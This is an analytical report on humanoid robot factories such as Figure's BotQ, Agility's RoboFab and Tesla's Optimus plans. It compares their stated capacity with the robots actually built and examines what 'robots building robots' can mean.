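# Humanoid robot factories and the plan to have robots build robots

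## What a humanoid factory does and what "robots building robots" can mean

A humanoid robot is a general-purpose robot with arms and a roughly human layout, usually on legs and sometimes on wheels. For decades engineers built humanoids a few at a time, as prototypes and largely by hand. More recently, several companies have opened or announced plants that make only humanoids. The Californian company Figure has BotQ, Agility Robotics in Oregon has RoboFab, and the Chinese company UBTech started up a plant in Liuzhou in September 2026. Some of the companies intend to put their robots to work in the plants that make them, which they advertise as "robots building robots".

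"Robots building robots" can describe a factory where robots carry boxes, which is an ordinary factory with new equipment. It can also describe an industry in which robots do everything, from mining onward. Such an industry could grow without hiring anyone, and AI systems that ran on its products would no longer need human labour for their hardware.

### The parts of a humanoid

Most of a humanoid robot's mechanical parts are in its joints. Each joint is moved by an actuator, which combines a motor with gears or a screw, bearings, sensors and drive electronics. The motor spins fast but with little force, the gears reduce the speed and increase the force, the sensors measure the joint's position, and the electronics regulate the current. In *BotQ*, its March 2025 announcement of the plant, Figure said its supply chain could support 100,000 robots or 3 million actuators, which is 30 actuators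 per robot. The actuators differ from joint to joint, and Figure makes more than ten types.

The hands are intricate machines. On Figure 03, the model that BotQ produces, each palm has a camera that can see an object inside a cupboard when the head cameras cannot, and the fingertips have sensors that register a pressure of three grams. The battery pack contains cells, the connections between them and a circuit that guards against faults, and it recharges through coils in the feet when the robot steps onto a stand. Software on an onboard computer turns readings from the cameras, microphones and joint sensors into commands for the actuators. A frame of cast, moulded and stamped parts carries all of this, and wiring links the computer and battery to the joints. Because Figure wants to sell to households, it covers the outside with foam and washable cloth.

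### From delivery to burn-in

Most parts arrive from suppliers rather than being made from raw material at the plant. The first step is incoming inspection, where the plant checks deliveries against its specifications and rejects bad parts. In its account of how it raised production in early 2026, Figure described qualifying hundreds of suppliers against such criteria. The way a supplier makes a part also limits how many robots a plant can build. Some parts of Figure's earlier model took more than a week to cut on a computer-controlled machine, but their replacements take under 20 seconds to form in a steel mould, once the mould has been made.

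Parts then go to the module lines. A module is a finished unit such as an actuator, a hand or a battery pack, and BotQ has a separate line for each critical module. Software tracks the parts and test results across more than 150 networked workstations, and the plant checks the work at more than 50 points in the process. Early checks save work because a faulty gearbox is much easier to replace on a bench than inside a robot's hip.

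Final assembly joins finished modules such as arms, legs, battery and head into a working robot. Much of the work is fastening, since a single UBTech robot has more than 2,000 screws in over 50 sizes, according to *每10分钟下线1台 机器人造机器人！优必选超级智慧工厂年规划产能超万台* (张 and 刘, 2026), a Shenzhen news report on the company's Liuzhou plant. UBTech did not use a fixed assembly line there. Workbenches rotate 360 degrees to give access from every side, powered lifting aids support heavy parts, and a tightening system feeds the screws, matches the torque to each one and stores the result.

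The finished robot still has to pass its tests. At BotQ, it goes through more than 80 functional checks, then a burn-in where it squats, presses its arms overhead and jogs for thousands of cycles so that weak parts fail before it leaves the factory. 曹 (2026) reports in *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf* that UBTech tests each robot for more than four hours and inspects its surface in a tunnel of lights.

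Announcements about such plants tend to mix up stated capacity, output and cycle time. Stated capacity is the number of robots a company says a plant could make in a year, whether or not it makes them. Output is the number the plant has built in a given period. Cycle time is the interval between one finished robot and the next while the line is running, so it excludes stoppages. The Liuzhou plant has a design cycle time of ten minutes and a stated capacity of just over 10,000 robots a year. Building 10,000 robots at that rate would take about 1,670 hours, or some 208 eight-hour shifts. The stated capacity is therefore roughly what the plant would make in a working year at its design speed, running one shift a day, and does not show how many robots it has built.

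First-pass yield, the share of units that pass their tests without rework, also limits output. Figure reported a yield of 99.3% for its battery line but only "over 80%" for whole robots at the end of the line, so up to one robot in five needed more work. A complete robot can fail in far more ways than a battery, and such a gap is to be expected on a new production line.

Labour content is the hours of work needed to make one robot. If 200 people each work 40 hours a week and finish 80 robots a week (invented numbers), the plant's labour content is 100 hours per robot. That excludes the hours that suppliers' workers spend on motors, chips and castings. A company can therefore lower its plant's figure by buying modules it used to build, even if the total hours of work stay the same, so a labour content figure means little without a statement of whose hours it includes.

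### Five claims under one slogan

"Robots building robots" can stand for at least five claims, and proof of a modest one lends little support to a bolder one.

In its most modest sense, "robots building robots" means that fixed machines automate some of the steps. BotQ has an automatic dispenser that greases gearboxes, because it places the grease more accurately than a worker with a grease gun. It also has a station where a machine that Figure calls a robot picks up, scans and tests every battery cell before assembly. In that sense a robot already helps to build robots at BotQ, just as robot arms have helped to build cars since the 1960s. An equipment list or a walk through the plant is enough to confirm this, but it doesn't show whether humanoids are useful in a factory.

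Humanoids may also carry materials. At Liuzhou, UBTech's Cruzr robots work with human operators to unstack and stack boxes, load parts and move them, as reported in Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes as "Robots Making Robots" Takes Shape* (2026). Driverless carts and forklifts share the transport. Figure planned to use humanoids the same way at BotQ, reasoning that it wouldn't need to install conveyors if robots walked between stations. A log of a normal month would be good evidence if it showed how many boxes the robots moved, how often a person had to step in, and how many people worked on that route before and after the robots arrived. Press accounts of the Liuzhou plant follow UBTech's own announcement and give none of these numbers. For final assembly, they list robot arms, lifting aids and carts, but no humanoids. This suggests that humanoids don't do that harder job, since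 UBTech sells them and would very likely have said so if they did.

Assembly is harder because parts have to align to within a fraction of a millimetre, cables bend, and a screw can go in crooked. Figure promised in March 2025 that its humanoids would assemble "key components", and expected to start within the year, as The Robot Report noted in *Figure AI unveils BotQ high-volume humanoid manufacturing facility* (2025). About a year later, Figure said the robots from BotQ were going to internal research, data collection, work on household chores and the development of commercial uses. It did not list work on BotQ's own lines. Some robots may still have worked there, but the omission suggests that the factory was not a major user of its own robots.

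Videos are the usual evidence that humanoids can do assembly work, but they are weak evidence. A clip can show that a robot completed an operation once, but it rarely shows how many attempts came before, whether a person was controlling it remotely, or what share of the plant's units the robot worked on. Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou, published a widely watched video of a humanoid doing assembly in its factory and called it "an actual deployment". *I Toured Unitree's Factory. I'm More Bullish on the West Than Ever* (Chen, 2026) reports that the prospectus for Unitree's stock market listing described the same work as a pilot and the company's assembly as "currently mainly manual". The prospectus deserves more trust where the two conflict, because a company answers to regulators for what it says there.

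Evidence that robots can do assembly work should also cover their speed. UBTech said in January 2026 that its Walker S2 humanoids were at most half as efficient as human workers, according to *UBTech*, a comment by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. If efficiency here means pace, such a robot needs at least 16 hours to do what a person does in eight. That might be acceptable for a machine that works through the night, but only if its first-pass yield stays high and nobody has to stand beside it. A convincing claim about assembly would name the operation, compare the robot's pace and yield with a worker's, and give the number of human interventions per shift, including remote ones.

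A much stronger claim is that robots do all the work in the plant. To meet it, the plant would have to run for months with almost no human labour, including for repairs, rework, cleaning and the changeover to a new model. One unattended night shift would not be enough if technicians spent the next day clearing faults. There is a partial precedent. FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robot arms, has for years run lines on which arms build arms for long stretches with nobody present, though people still design, maintain and supply those lines.

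The boldest claim is that robots will also do the work outside the plant, making the parts, the machines that make the parts, and the materials. Closure measures this as the share of everything a production system needs to copy itself that the system makes itself. For example, a blacksmith setting up a second forge can make the hammers, tongs and chisels, but has to buy the anvil, the leather for the bellows, the iron and the coal. If the smith makes 15 of the 20 kinds of thing the forge needs, closure is 75% by count. It is far lower by weight, because the anvil and the coal are heavy. And the second forge can't run without coal, even if the smith makes everything else.

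Figure describes BotQ as "vertically integrated", meaning that the company designs the modules and assembles the most important ones itself. This does not imply high closure, because outside vendors make most of the individual parts. Figure counts more than three dozen classes of bought-in goods, many of which need specialised processes such as motor winding or the making of flexible screens. To establish the strongest claim, that robots build robots without people, someone would have to trace every item in the robot, and every machine used on it, back to raw materials in the ground and find no human work at any step.

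Closure and labour content are separate measures. A plant could run without workers and still have almost no closure, because all its parts are made elsewhere. The world economy has complete closure, since it buys nothing from outside, but it depends on the labour of billions of people. A self-reproducing industrial base is a set of mines, power plants, factories and robots that can copy all its own parts without human labour, so it needs both complete closure and no labour content. If one existed, its most important measure would be its doubling time, which is how long its stock of robots or factories takes to double. Over a decade, the stock would grow about a thousandfold if it doubled every year, but only twofold if its doubling time were ten years.

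### Where the idea comes from

The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, and derives from a Czech word for forced labour. In the play, an island factory makes artificial workers, who rise up and kill almost everyone. They then discover that they cannot make more of themselves, because a woman at the factory has burnt the only copy of the recipe. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need in order to copy itself. His design has a constructor, which builds whatever a written description specifies, a copier, which duplicates descriptions, and a controller, which runs the other two in turn. When the machine is given a description of itself, the constructor builds a second constructor, copier and controller, the copier duplicates the description, and the controller passes the duplicate to the new machine, which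 can then copy itself too. Because the machine copies the description as well as following it, the description need not contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end. The design shows how a machine could copy itself, but it assumes an unlimited supply of ready-made parts.

In a survey of research on artificial life, Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, wrote that factories where robots construct robots had never existed outside fiction. FANUC's lines show that this is true only for the more demanding meanings of "robots building robots". The survey calls machines that copy themselves while also producing useful goods "maker-replicators", and a self-reproducing industrial base would be one. In February 2026, in a post that Finviz reproduced, Elon Musk wrote that Optimus, the humanoid from his company Tesla, "will be the first Von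 Neumann machine" and would be able to build a civilisation by itself on any viable planet. This is the boldest of the five claims, and Musk made it when the public evidence concerned the modest ones.

The best place to start testing such statements is the number of robots built compared with stated capacity, because it is the easiest thing to count. This comparison comes first for BotQ and RoboFab, then for the larger plans of Tesla, UBTech, the Chinese carmaker XPeng and others. The next steps are to establish which jobs robots and people each do inside the plants, and then which parts, materials and machines come from outside. Those two findings make it possible to estimate closure, which a 1980 NASA study tried to work out for a factory on the Moon. Closure and labour content limit how short the doubling time could be. Whether AI systems could do without human labour can be addressed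 only after all these questions are answered.

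## Comparing stated capacity with robots built: BotQ and RoboFab

A figure for the size of a robot factory may be a design limit, a cycle time, a run rate or a count of robots finished between two dates. A design limit is what the plant could make with all the staff, equipment, parts and orders its planners assumed. A run rate is the output of a good week or month scaled up to a year. Only the count measures actual output. To work out output from the other three, a reader needs to know the working hours, stoppages and failures, which companies seldom publish.

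The conversion is a multiplication:

robots per year = robots per hour while the line runs × hours scheduled per year × share of those hours in which the line really runs

A line that finishes one robot an hour, running two eight-hour shifts five days a week, could build 4,160 robots a year. If the line is stopped for a fifth of that time, 3,328 robots reach the final test. The number shipped then depends on how the plant handles failures. If technicians repair and retest failed robots on a separate bench, all 3,328 may ship. If failed robots go back through the same test station as new ones, and a fifth fail each time, each robot needs an average of 1.25 tests to pass. A station that can test one robot an hour then passes only 0.8 robots an hour on average.

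Working hours usually affect output more than stoppages or failures do, and the table leaves out both of those. It shows how many robots a plant would make at one an hour under different working patterns, and the pace it would need to make 12,000 a year.

| Working pattern | Hours a year | Robots a year at one an hour | Robots an hour needed for 12,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eight-hour shift, five days a week | 2,080 | 2,080 | 5.8 |
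| Two shifts, five days a week | 4,160 | 4,160 | 2.9 |
| Three shifts, five days a week | 6,240 | 6,240 | 1.9 |
| Without pause all year | 8,760 | 8,760 | 1.37 |

An outsider can also check a company's count of robots built against other numbers that must rise and fall with it, such as parts used, people employed and money received. Parts are the useful check for BotQ, while staff and money are the useful ones for RoboFab because Agility recently had to disclose its finances.

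### BotQ's capacity and its first thousand robots

In March 2025 Figure said that BotQ's first production line would be able to make "up to 12,000" robots a year, which was a design limit. The company had finished designing Figure 03 but gave no count of robots built. It also said suppliers could support 100,000 robots "in the next four years", which could mean a total or a yearly rate. A total of 100,000 would average 25,000 a year, about twice the line's limit. A rate of 100,000 a year by 2029 would be more than eight times the limit. Either way, the claim covers only what suppliers could deliver if Figure ordered it, and Figure announced no such orders.

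BotQ's stated capacity of 12,000 robots a year depended on a redesign. Figure had timed every process in making its previous model, Figure 02, and found that the number of parts and the way it made them accounted for most of the assembly time. Cutting parts from solid metal suits a prototype, because a change to the design needs only a new program. For Figure 03, the company switched to moulding, casting and stamping, and merged parts so that workers had fewer pieces to join. A mould is expensive but makes each part cheaply, so the saving depends on how many robots the company builds. To use invented figures, a mould that costs $80,000 and saves $400 per part pays for itself at the 200th part. If each robot uses one such part, a company that stops at 50 robots loses $60,000 on the mould, while one that builds 1,000 saves $320,000 after paying for it.

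The redesign seems to have cut costs. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* that a Figure 03 costs 90% less than its predecessor, though some of that fall must come from volume and cheaper components. But moulds tie a plant to one design, since a new shape needs a new mould.

Figure's next account of BotQ is undated, but eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Factory Just Hit a Major Production Milestone* (2026) covered it on 30 April 2026. Figure had delivered more than 350 Figure 03 robots and had gone from one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days, which it called a 24-fold improvement. eWeek wrote that the factory "now pumps out a new robot every hour". Figure wrote only that it had "demonstrated" the cycle time of one robot an hour that its production targets required, which a plant can do in an afternoon without sustaining that rate.

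The 24-fold improvement holds only if BotQ works around the clock. At one robot an hour, a plant running a single eight-hour shift makes eight robots a day, an eightfold increase from one a day. The count of 350 robots fits the eightfold increase better. If output had climbed steadily from one to 24 robots a day over 120 days, BotQ would have averaged 12.5 a day and built about 1,500. A steady climb from one to eight a day, working only on weekdays, would have produced about 380. BotQ could also have reached 350 by making nearly all of its progress in the last week or two, so it may have been working around the clock by the end of April, but it can't have done much round-the-clock work before then.

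Building one robot an hour is also too slow to produce 12,000 a year, as the last row of the table shows. Figure described this as the rate it needed to meet its targets, so it was either aiming for fewer than 12,000 a year by 2026 or expecting to add equipment later.

Figure's reported parts output is reasonably consistent with its robot count. The company said it had made more than 9,000 actuators and shipped more than 500 battery packs. Its supplier claim implies 30 actuators per robot, so 9,000 would be enough for 300 robots, slightly fewer than it had delivered. But the 30 is probably rounded, and 350 robots with about 26 actuators each would account for all 9,000. The 500 battery packs would leave around 150 for spares and unfinished robots. All these numbers come from Figure, so they don't independently verify the robot count, but an inflated count would probably have matched them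 less well.

The next milestone gives a better measure of output. Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, announced the 1,000th Figure 03 on 23 July 2026, according to the news site AlgeriaTech. That implies about 650 robots in the 84 days after 30 April, or 7.7 a day counting weekends and nearly 11 per weekday. At one robot an hour, BotQ would have needed to run for about a third of all the hours in the period, which is just under eight hours a day for seven days a week, or about 11 hours a day for five.

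This is an annual rate of about 2,800 robots, a little under a quarter of the 12,000. The estimate is moderately uncertain because Figure rounded the April count, which may have been some days old when the company published it. If it was two weeks old, the average falls to 6.6 robots a day and the annual rate to about 2,400. The two counts also don't prove the hourly pace, because a line that took two hours per robot and ran for 15 hours a day would give the same total. They do show that BotQ had moved beyond prototype volumes and kept up several robots a day for almost three months, which is much better evidence than the April demonstration.

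In early November 2026, Adcock was still citing the 1,000th robot, but this is not evidence that production had slowed. At the pace of May to July, BotQ would not have reached the next round number, its 2,000th robot, until around the end of November. Adcock also said that Figure had fully designed its next model, Figure 04, and a change of model would be an ordinary reason for output to dip.

These figures don't measure demand. The uses Figure listed for its robots in April were mostly its own research and development. A company that is its own main customer can keep its factory running as long as it has the money, and Figure had more than $2 billion in cash in November, according to Koetsier.

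### RoboFab's plan and the robots Agility has built

Agility Robotics makes Digit, a humanoid with birdlike legs that carries plastic totes around warehouses and factories. The company's *Opening RoboFab* (2023), published 18 months before Figure announced BotQ, described its plant in Salem, Oregon, as the first factory for humanoid robots. Agility expected the 70,000-square-foot (6,500 m²) plant to have a capacity of hundreds of robots in its first year and said it could later scale to more than 10,000 a year, with more than 500 workers. It also planned to have Digits carry totes in the plant. Agility planned to deliver robots to its first customers in 2024 and sell them to anyone in 2025.

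If the planned 500 workers each work 2,000 hours a year and make 10,000 robots, each robot takes 100 hours of labour. That is plausible for assembling a complicated machine from bought parts, so 10,000 a year was not absurd as a design limit. But that output required all 500 workers, and Agility later testified to the Senate commerce committee that it had "more than 300 employees" across Oregon, Pennsylvania and California, including its engineers. The plant could not have been near full output with so few people unless Agility had found a way to build each Digit with far less labour.

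A journalist who visited in September 2024 found the newest version of Digit lying on a table without its limbs while engineers checked the design (Bloomberg Law, *Agility Robotics, Maker of Humanoid Bots, Shows Off ‘RoboFab’*, 2024). The product was still changing a year after the announcement.

Better evidence became available in September 2026, as Agility prepared to join the stock market by merging with Churchill Capital Corp XI, a listed shell company whose only purpose was to merge with a private business. US law required the two companies to file a detailed document, Form S-4, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator. Agility reported net sales of $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, noted that Figure and other private American humanoid makers had not disclosed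 their finances in this way.

The filing gives enough detail to estimate how many robots those sales involved. Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics*, an analysis for an investment firm, found that outright sales of robots brought in $1.55 million. One buyer, an investor in Agility, had ordered five robots for $1,050,000, or $210,000 each. At that price, $1.55 million would buy about seven robots. Nearly two thirds of the year's sales were to parties with a stake in the company or other ties to it.

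Sales figures leave out most of Agility's robots because the company prefers to rent them, for about $8,500 a month plus a one-time deployment fee of $25,000. Agility keeps ownership of the rented robots, so they appear among its own assets. Sankar calculated from the accounts that about $10 million worth of robots moved from inventory into the deployed fleet in 2025. The parts for one Digit cost upwards of $125,000 before labour and overheads, so a book value of $150,000 to $300,000 per robot seems reasonable. On that assumption, Agility put between 33 and 67 robots into service. Adding the seven it sold gives roughly 40 to 75 robots for the year.

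This estimate is crude because it omits robots that Agility built for its own tests and may include some built in 2024. But other evidence points to the same order of magnitude. 钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the filings, cites an outside estimate of several dozen Digits in pilots or paid work. Agility reports that its robots have logged 65,000 operating hours at nine customer facilities since deployments began. One robot working a single weekday shift would log 2,080 hours a year, so the total equals about 31 robots doing so for one year. Hundreds of robots on that schedule would have passed 65,000 hours within months.

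The numbers are smaller still at individual customers. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) lists three robots at GXO, a logistics company whose warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, is Digit's best-documented workplace. Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm had contracted for seven and was deploying three in April. Agility's slides listed eight robots at the parts maker Schaeffler, but Schaeffler reported three in both December 2025 and July 2026. That discrepancy is a reason to prefer a customer's count to a supplier's.

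Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $174,362, with no robot sales. At $8,500 per robot per month, that would pay for about 20 robot-months, or three to four robots rented for the full six months. The working fleet is probably larger, since pilots may be cheap or free, but revenue this low is hard to reconcile with a factory in volume production.

Output of a few dozen a year is below 1% of 10,000. Agility's wording has become more careful. In 2023 it said RoboFab had the capability to produce "more than 10,000 robots per year". In June 2026 Quartz (2026) reported that the plant was "designed to produce up to 10,000 units annually", and the company's website gives 10,000 as "peak capacity". The website also says Agility assembles Digit "without heavy industrial machinery", in modular work cells that it can add to. Its spending is consistent with this. Agility spent only $3.9 million on property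 and equipment in 2024, the year it fitted out the plant, and $2.5 million in 2025. RoboFab therefore seems to be a building in which Agility could install more cells and employ more people, rather than an idle production line for 10,000 robots. The unused capacity costs little to hold, but the 10,000 figure is a weaker claim than it would be for a plant already equipped to build that many.

### Agility's forecasts compared with its capacity

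Agility's S-4 also forecast about 800 Digits of the new fifth generation in 2027, about 7,000 in 2030 and up to 25,000 in 2035. Sankar's reading shows that these figures count all the robots "deployed and operating" in each year, so the yearly production needed to reach them is much lower.

Growing from 800 robots to 7,000 in three years would take 6,200 new robots, or about 2,070 a year, which is a fifth of RoboFab's stated capacity. After 2030 Agility would also have to replace old robots. It assumes that a robot lasts five years, so every robot at work at the end of 2035 would have been built in the previous five years. Agility's forecast for that date is 25,000 robots at its most optimistic, which would require an average of 5,000 a year. That is about half of the stated capacity, a dozen years after the company announced it. Output would have to be above average in the later years as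 the fleet grew, but the figure of 10,000 a year still has little to do with any near-term plan.

Agility's figure of 800 robots in operation in 2027 already looks doubtful. Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 and, according to Nexithon Technologies, had built about ten by November. secwatch.observer's *Agility Robotics-Churchill XI SPAC set to close Nov 4* (2026), a summary of a later filing, puts deliveries to early customers in the first half of 2027 and general availability at the end of that year. Nearly all of the 800 would therefore have to go to early customers. Agility hoped for up to 25 committed deployments by the end of 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *SEC declares effective Churchill XI/Agility Robotics S-4* (2026). If those were 25 sites sharing 800 robots, each would have 32, four times the highest number that Agility gives for Schaeffler.

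At an investor day in October 2026, Agility's chief financial officer presented scenarios of 2,500 and 10,000 robots in service and said they had "no deployment date attached". 钛媒体 points out that this left investors to decide for themselves when the revenue might come. Without dates, the scenarios cannot be proven wrong and do not help in judging a factory's future output.

### Why capacity stands idle

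Low demand is the first explanation to check when a plant makes 1% of what it could. Peggy Johnson, Agility's chief executive, told investors in June 2026 that "the demand here is large and increasing", as quoted in ABC News' *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* (2026). She pointed to companies bringing production back to the United States, workers retiring and young people avoiding such jobs. Employers certainly want totes carried, but whether they want Digit to do it depends on how much it carries for $8,500 a month.

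Sankar put the full cost of a warehouse worker at $24 to $28 an hour, so the monthly fee would buy 300 to 350 hours of human work. A Digit that works one weekday shift costs about $49 an hour, and it must work two shifts to match a person's cost. This assumes the robot gets as much done in an hour as a person. At half that pace, it would need to work 600 to 700 of the roughly 730 hours in a month to break even.

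Nobody has published the number of totes a Digit moves per hour. 钛媒体 averaged the 100,000 totes that Digit had moved at Flowery Branch over about 17 months and got 196 a day for the whole site, roughly what one experienced worker moves in a shift. The robots may often have been idle because the site had no totes for them, so this figure is a poor measure of their top speed, but it helps explain why the customer, GXO, is cautious. Its chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, said in August 2026 that the company had not yet earned a return on its humanoids and expected one to take a few more years. In October GXO nevertheless signed up two more sites for Digit. It is also testing humanoids from Agility's competitors Apptronik and Reflex Robotics. GXO seems to be paying to learn about humanoids, which takes only a handful of robots per site.

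The exception is a single order for 1,000 Digit 5 robots. Agility's filing puts its potential value at more than $300 million, depending on milestones, features and specifications. The buyer is a related party and receives warrants (rights to buy Agility shares) as the robots go into service. Each task that Digit 5 masters at an agreed speed releases another batch of the order. If every condition is met, RoboFab would complete the order in about five weeks at its stated capacity.

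Redesign also limits output. Customers have little reason to rent many Digit 4s when a better model is a year away, and Agility has little reason to build them. Earlier Digits generally work in areas closed off from people, while Digit 5 is supposed to work beside them, which would open up far more of a typical warehouse. GXO's new sites will start with Digit 4 and switch later. Building too many of an old model is expensive. Agility wrote down its assets by $2.8 million in 2025, and Sankar suspects that much of this was for older robots that lost their value before the end of their assumed five-year life. The S-4 gave the end of 2026 as the date for the first Digit 5s, and the delay into 2027 leaves the plant with nothing to build in quantity for longer.

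Reliability limits how many robots a company can support, regardless of how many it can build. Suppose a robot works 2,000 hours a year and needs a technician once every 200 hours (an invented number, since neither company publishes the real one). A fleet of 50 would need 500 visits a year, which two or three technicians could manage, but a fleet of 10,000 would need 100,000. Until failures become rare, a company's repair costs will grow with every robot it ships. Agility reports an accuracy of about 98% at GXO while the robot is on task. If a person has to deal with the other 2%, that is four totes a day at Flowery Branch's average rate, but 200 a day at a site that moves 10,000. Figure has set up procedures for recalls and fleet-wide upgrades and built its own system for managing repairs.

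Finance is also a factor. A carmaker is paid when it sells a car, but Agility pays for a rented Digit upfront and recovers the cost month by month. Sankar calculated that recovery takes about 21 months at the expected launch cost, and that the hardware for 1,000 robots would tie up $150 million. Agility had $103 million at the end of 2025, after using up almost $100 million that year. Its management warned that, without new money, its cash would run out within twelve months.

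The merger raised less than planned because Churchill's shareholders withdrew more than 60% of their money, as shareholders in a shell company may do before it merges. Turoczy (2026) reported in *Agility SPAC merger approved, with Nasdaq trading expected November 5, 2026* that Agility raised about $465 million before expenses, including $100 million it had already received, instead of the $620 million expected in June. Agility's financial model assumes $175 million for research, sales and administration in 2026. If Agility paid for 1,000 robots out of the $465 million, the rest would cover less than two years of such spending. Lenders could finance part of the fleet, and Agility wants them to, but Sankar found no sign in the S-4 that Agility had ever borrowed against its robots.

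These causes reinforce one another. Slow robots keep orders small, which keeps costs high, and high costs make each rented robot harder to finance. Figure has so far avoided most of these problems by using its robots itself and paying for them with investors' money, which explains much of the difference in output between the two plants. BotQ has built more robots than RoboFab, but that isn't evidence that Figure has found more customers.

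### The case for building early

Both companies set up factories before they had customers for thousands of robots. Figure justified this in 2025 by arguing that humanoids lack the established suppliers that other industries have. A new carmaker can buy finished seats, brakes and gearboxes, but Figure found no one who sold the actuators, hands and batteries it wanted, so it had to design them itself. Assembling them itself also let it control their quality and see how long each step took. The timing data from Figure 02 led directly to the moulded parts of Figure 03, and Figure might not have had those data if it had hired another company to build its prototypes.

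Part of Agility's argument in 2023 was that RoboFab is about 30 miles from what was then its engineering centre, so engineers can watch workers struggle with a part and change it. Agility also expects the cost of a robot to fall steeply with volume, through bulk discounts and a cheaper actuator design. It therefore has a reason to build ahead of demand, because customers who refuse today's robot might accept one that costs a fraction as much. Sankar pointed out that this is difficult because the company has to pay for each reduction in cost before it sees the savings.

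The best argument for building many robots early is probably that a large fleet exposes rare failures. Figure said that running more robots for longer had revealed faults that were invisible at a smaller scale. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours of operation would appear about once in five years in a single robot working 2,000 hours a year, and engineers might dismiss it as a one-off. In a fleet of 350 such robots, it would appear 70 times a year, often enough for engineers to find the cause and confirm the repair. A fault that makes a robot fall on someone needs to be much rarer than that before robots can work in homes, so finding it requires a larger fleet. Figure also uses its robots to collect data for training the AI model that controls them.

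This argument supports building hundreds of robots, perhaps a few thousand, so it easily justifies BotQ's first thousand. It gives much less support to a capacity of 10,000 or 12,000 a year, because engineers learn little from the ten-thousandth copy of a flawed design that they did not learn from the thousandth, and each copy may need to be repaired or replaced. Spare capacity is still worth having if it costs little, as RoboFab's seems to, and if a good design might suddenly bring in orders. It is riskier when it consists of moulds and machines made for one model, and Figure had the successor to Figure 03 ready within months of building its thousandth.

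Agility could also have another company manufacture its robots. Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles electronics for many other brands, led the private share sale that raised about $200 million for Agility. According to an analysis by 钛媒体, Foxconn is a shareholder that could also manufacture Digit and become a customer. If Digit 5 sells well, Foxconn could probably add capacity faster than Agility could hire 500 people in Salem. Agility would then have less control over how its robots are made, and RoboFab might remain a place for early versions and small batches, close to how Agility uses it now.

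## Checking the larger plans: Tesla, UBTech, XPeng and others

Figure and Agility put the capacity of their plants at 12,000 and 10,000 robots a year. Tesla is aiming for a million a year at its factory in Fremont, California, and ten million at a plant it is building in Texas. UBTech's stated capacity at Liuzhou is close to Figure's and Agility's, but UBTech already sells humanoids by the thousand, most of them small. Tesla's official production figures leave out its robots, and most of the robots in UBTech's largest sales figure aren't made at Liuzhou, so both companies' output has to be worked out indirectly.

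### Tesla's target of a million robots a year

A million robots a year is about 20,000 a week. A line that never stopped would have to finish one every 32 seconds, and a line running two shifts five days a week, one every 15 seconds. If Tesla tested each robot for four hours, roughly as UBTech does, and ran without pause, it would have more than 450 robots under test at any moment, compared with about 24 at Liuzhou running at its design speed.

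Tesla announced the target in January 2026, when it told investors it would stop making the Model S and Model X and turn their lines at Fremont into a factory for its humanoid, Optimus. Executives warned that output would climb slowly at first, according to MarketBeat (2026). In its second-quarter report, Tesla listed its Optimus plants in California and Texas as under construction, with a dash in place of a capacity figure for each. It also warned that installed capacity is not the same as the current rate of production.

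On 21 October 2026, Tesla announced that production had started at Fremont. EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) reports that Tesla changed the plant's status to "Early Ramp" but still gave no capacity or production rate. Musk told investors on a call that day that Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of a line capable of making a million robots a year and would need "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate, according to Owens' *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (2026).

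Both statements can be true, since a nearly complete line may still make very little if the last few stations are missing or the design keeps changing. Fremont's target has a firmer basis than RoboFab's because most of Fremont's equipment is in place, while Agility would still have to install most of RoboFab's work cells. But Tesla has so far left the million out of its table of factory capacity, so the figure is best read as a design target.

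Tesla's own releases don't show how many robots it builds. Its production figures for the third quarter list 464,391 vehicles and 13.7 gigawatt-hours of energy storage, but no robots (Tesla, 2026). The best available number comes from the press. The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reported that production had increased roughly tenfold in recent months. Summarising that report, Lambert (2026) writes in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that Tesla built a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August.

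If "several hundred" means 300 to 500, Tesla's August pace equaled 16,000 to 26,000 robots a year. That is about 2% of the Fremont target, but five to nine times BotQ's average of 54 a week between May and July. The evidence for BotQ is better, because Figure gave two dated counts almost three months apart, while Tesla's number is a weekly rate for one month from one news report. Even so, Tesla was probably the largest American producer of humanoids by late summer.

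Tesla was therefore building hundreds of robots a week two months before it announced the start of production. The most likely explanation is that the August and October robots met different standards. Tesla described the October robots as its first humanoids of mass-production quality, according to 易 (2026) in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. The August robots were probably trial builds, and Lambert mentions fragile hands and misaligned parts on the line at that time. Nobody has published Tesla's first-pass yield, so an unknown share of the robots built each week may have needed rework.

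Tesla's managers were aiming for more than 1,000 robots a week by the end of 2026. This is the company's most useful target for outsiders, because they will soon be able to check it. At that rate, Fremont would make about 52,000 robots a year, or 5% of the million.

### Why outside customers must wait until late 2027

Musk's earlier dates for Optimus have been unreliable. In January 2025 he said Tesla would build 10,000 of the robots that year, and in January 2026 he admitted that none were doing useful work, according to Electrek. While Tesla was preparing to convert the Fremont lines, he promised only that production would start and told investors that the rate was "impossible to predict". Tesla did start production in October.

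On the October call, Musk said companies outside Tesla would get their first robots around the end of 2027. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) lists the reasons he gave. The hand is the most difficult piece of hardware. Its fingers have to be soft enough to hold delicate objects and tough enough for constant wear, and they can't heal as skin does. Some of the robot's custom gears are also not yet reliable.

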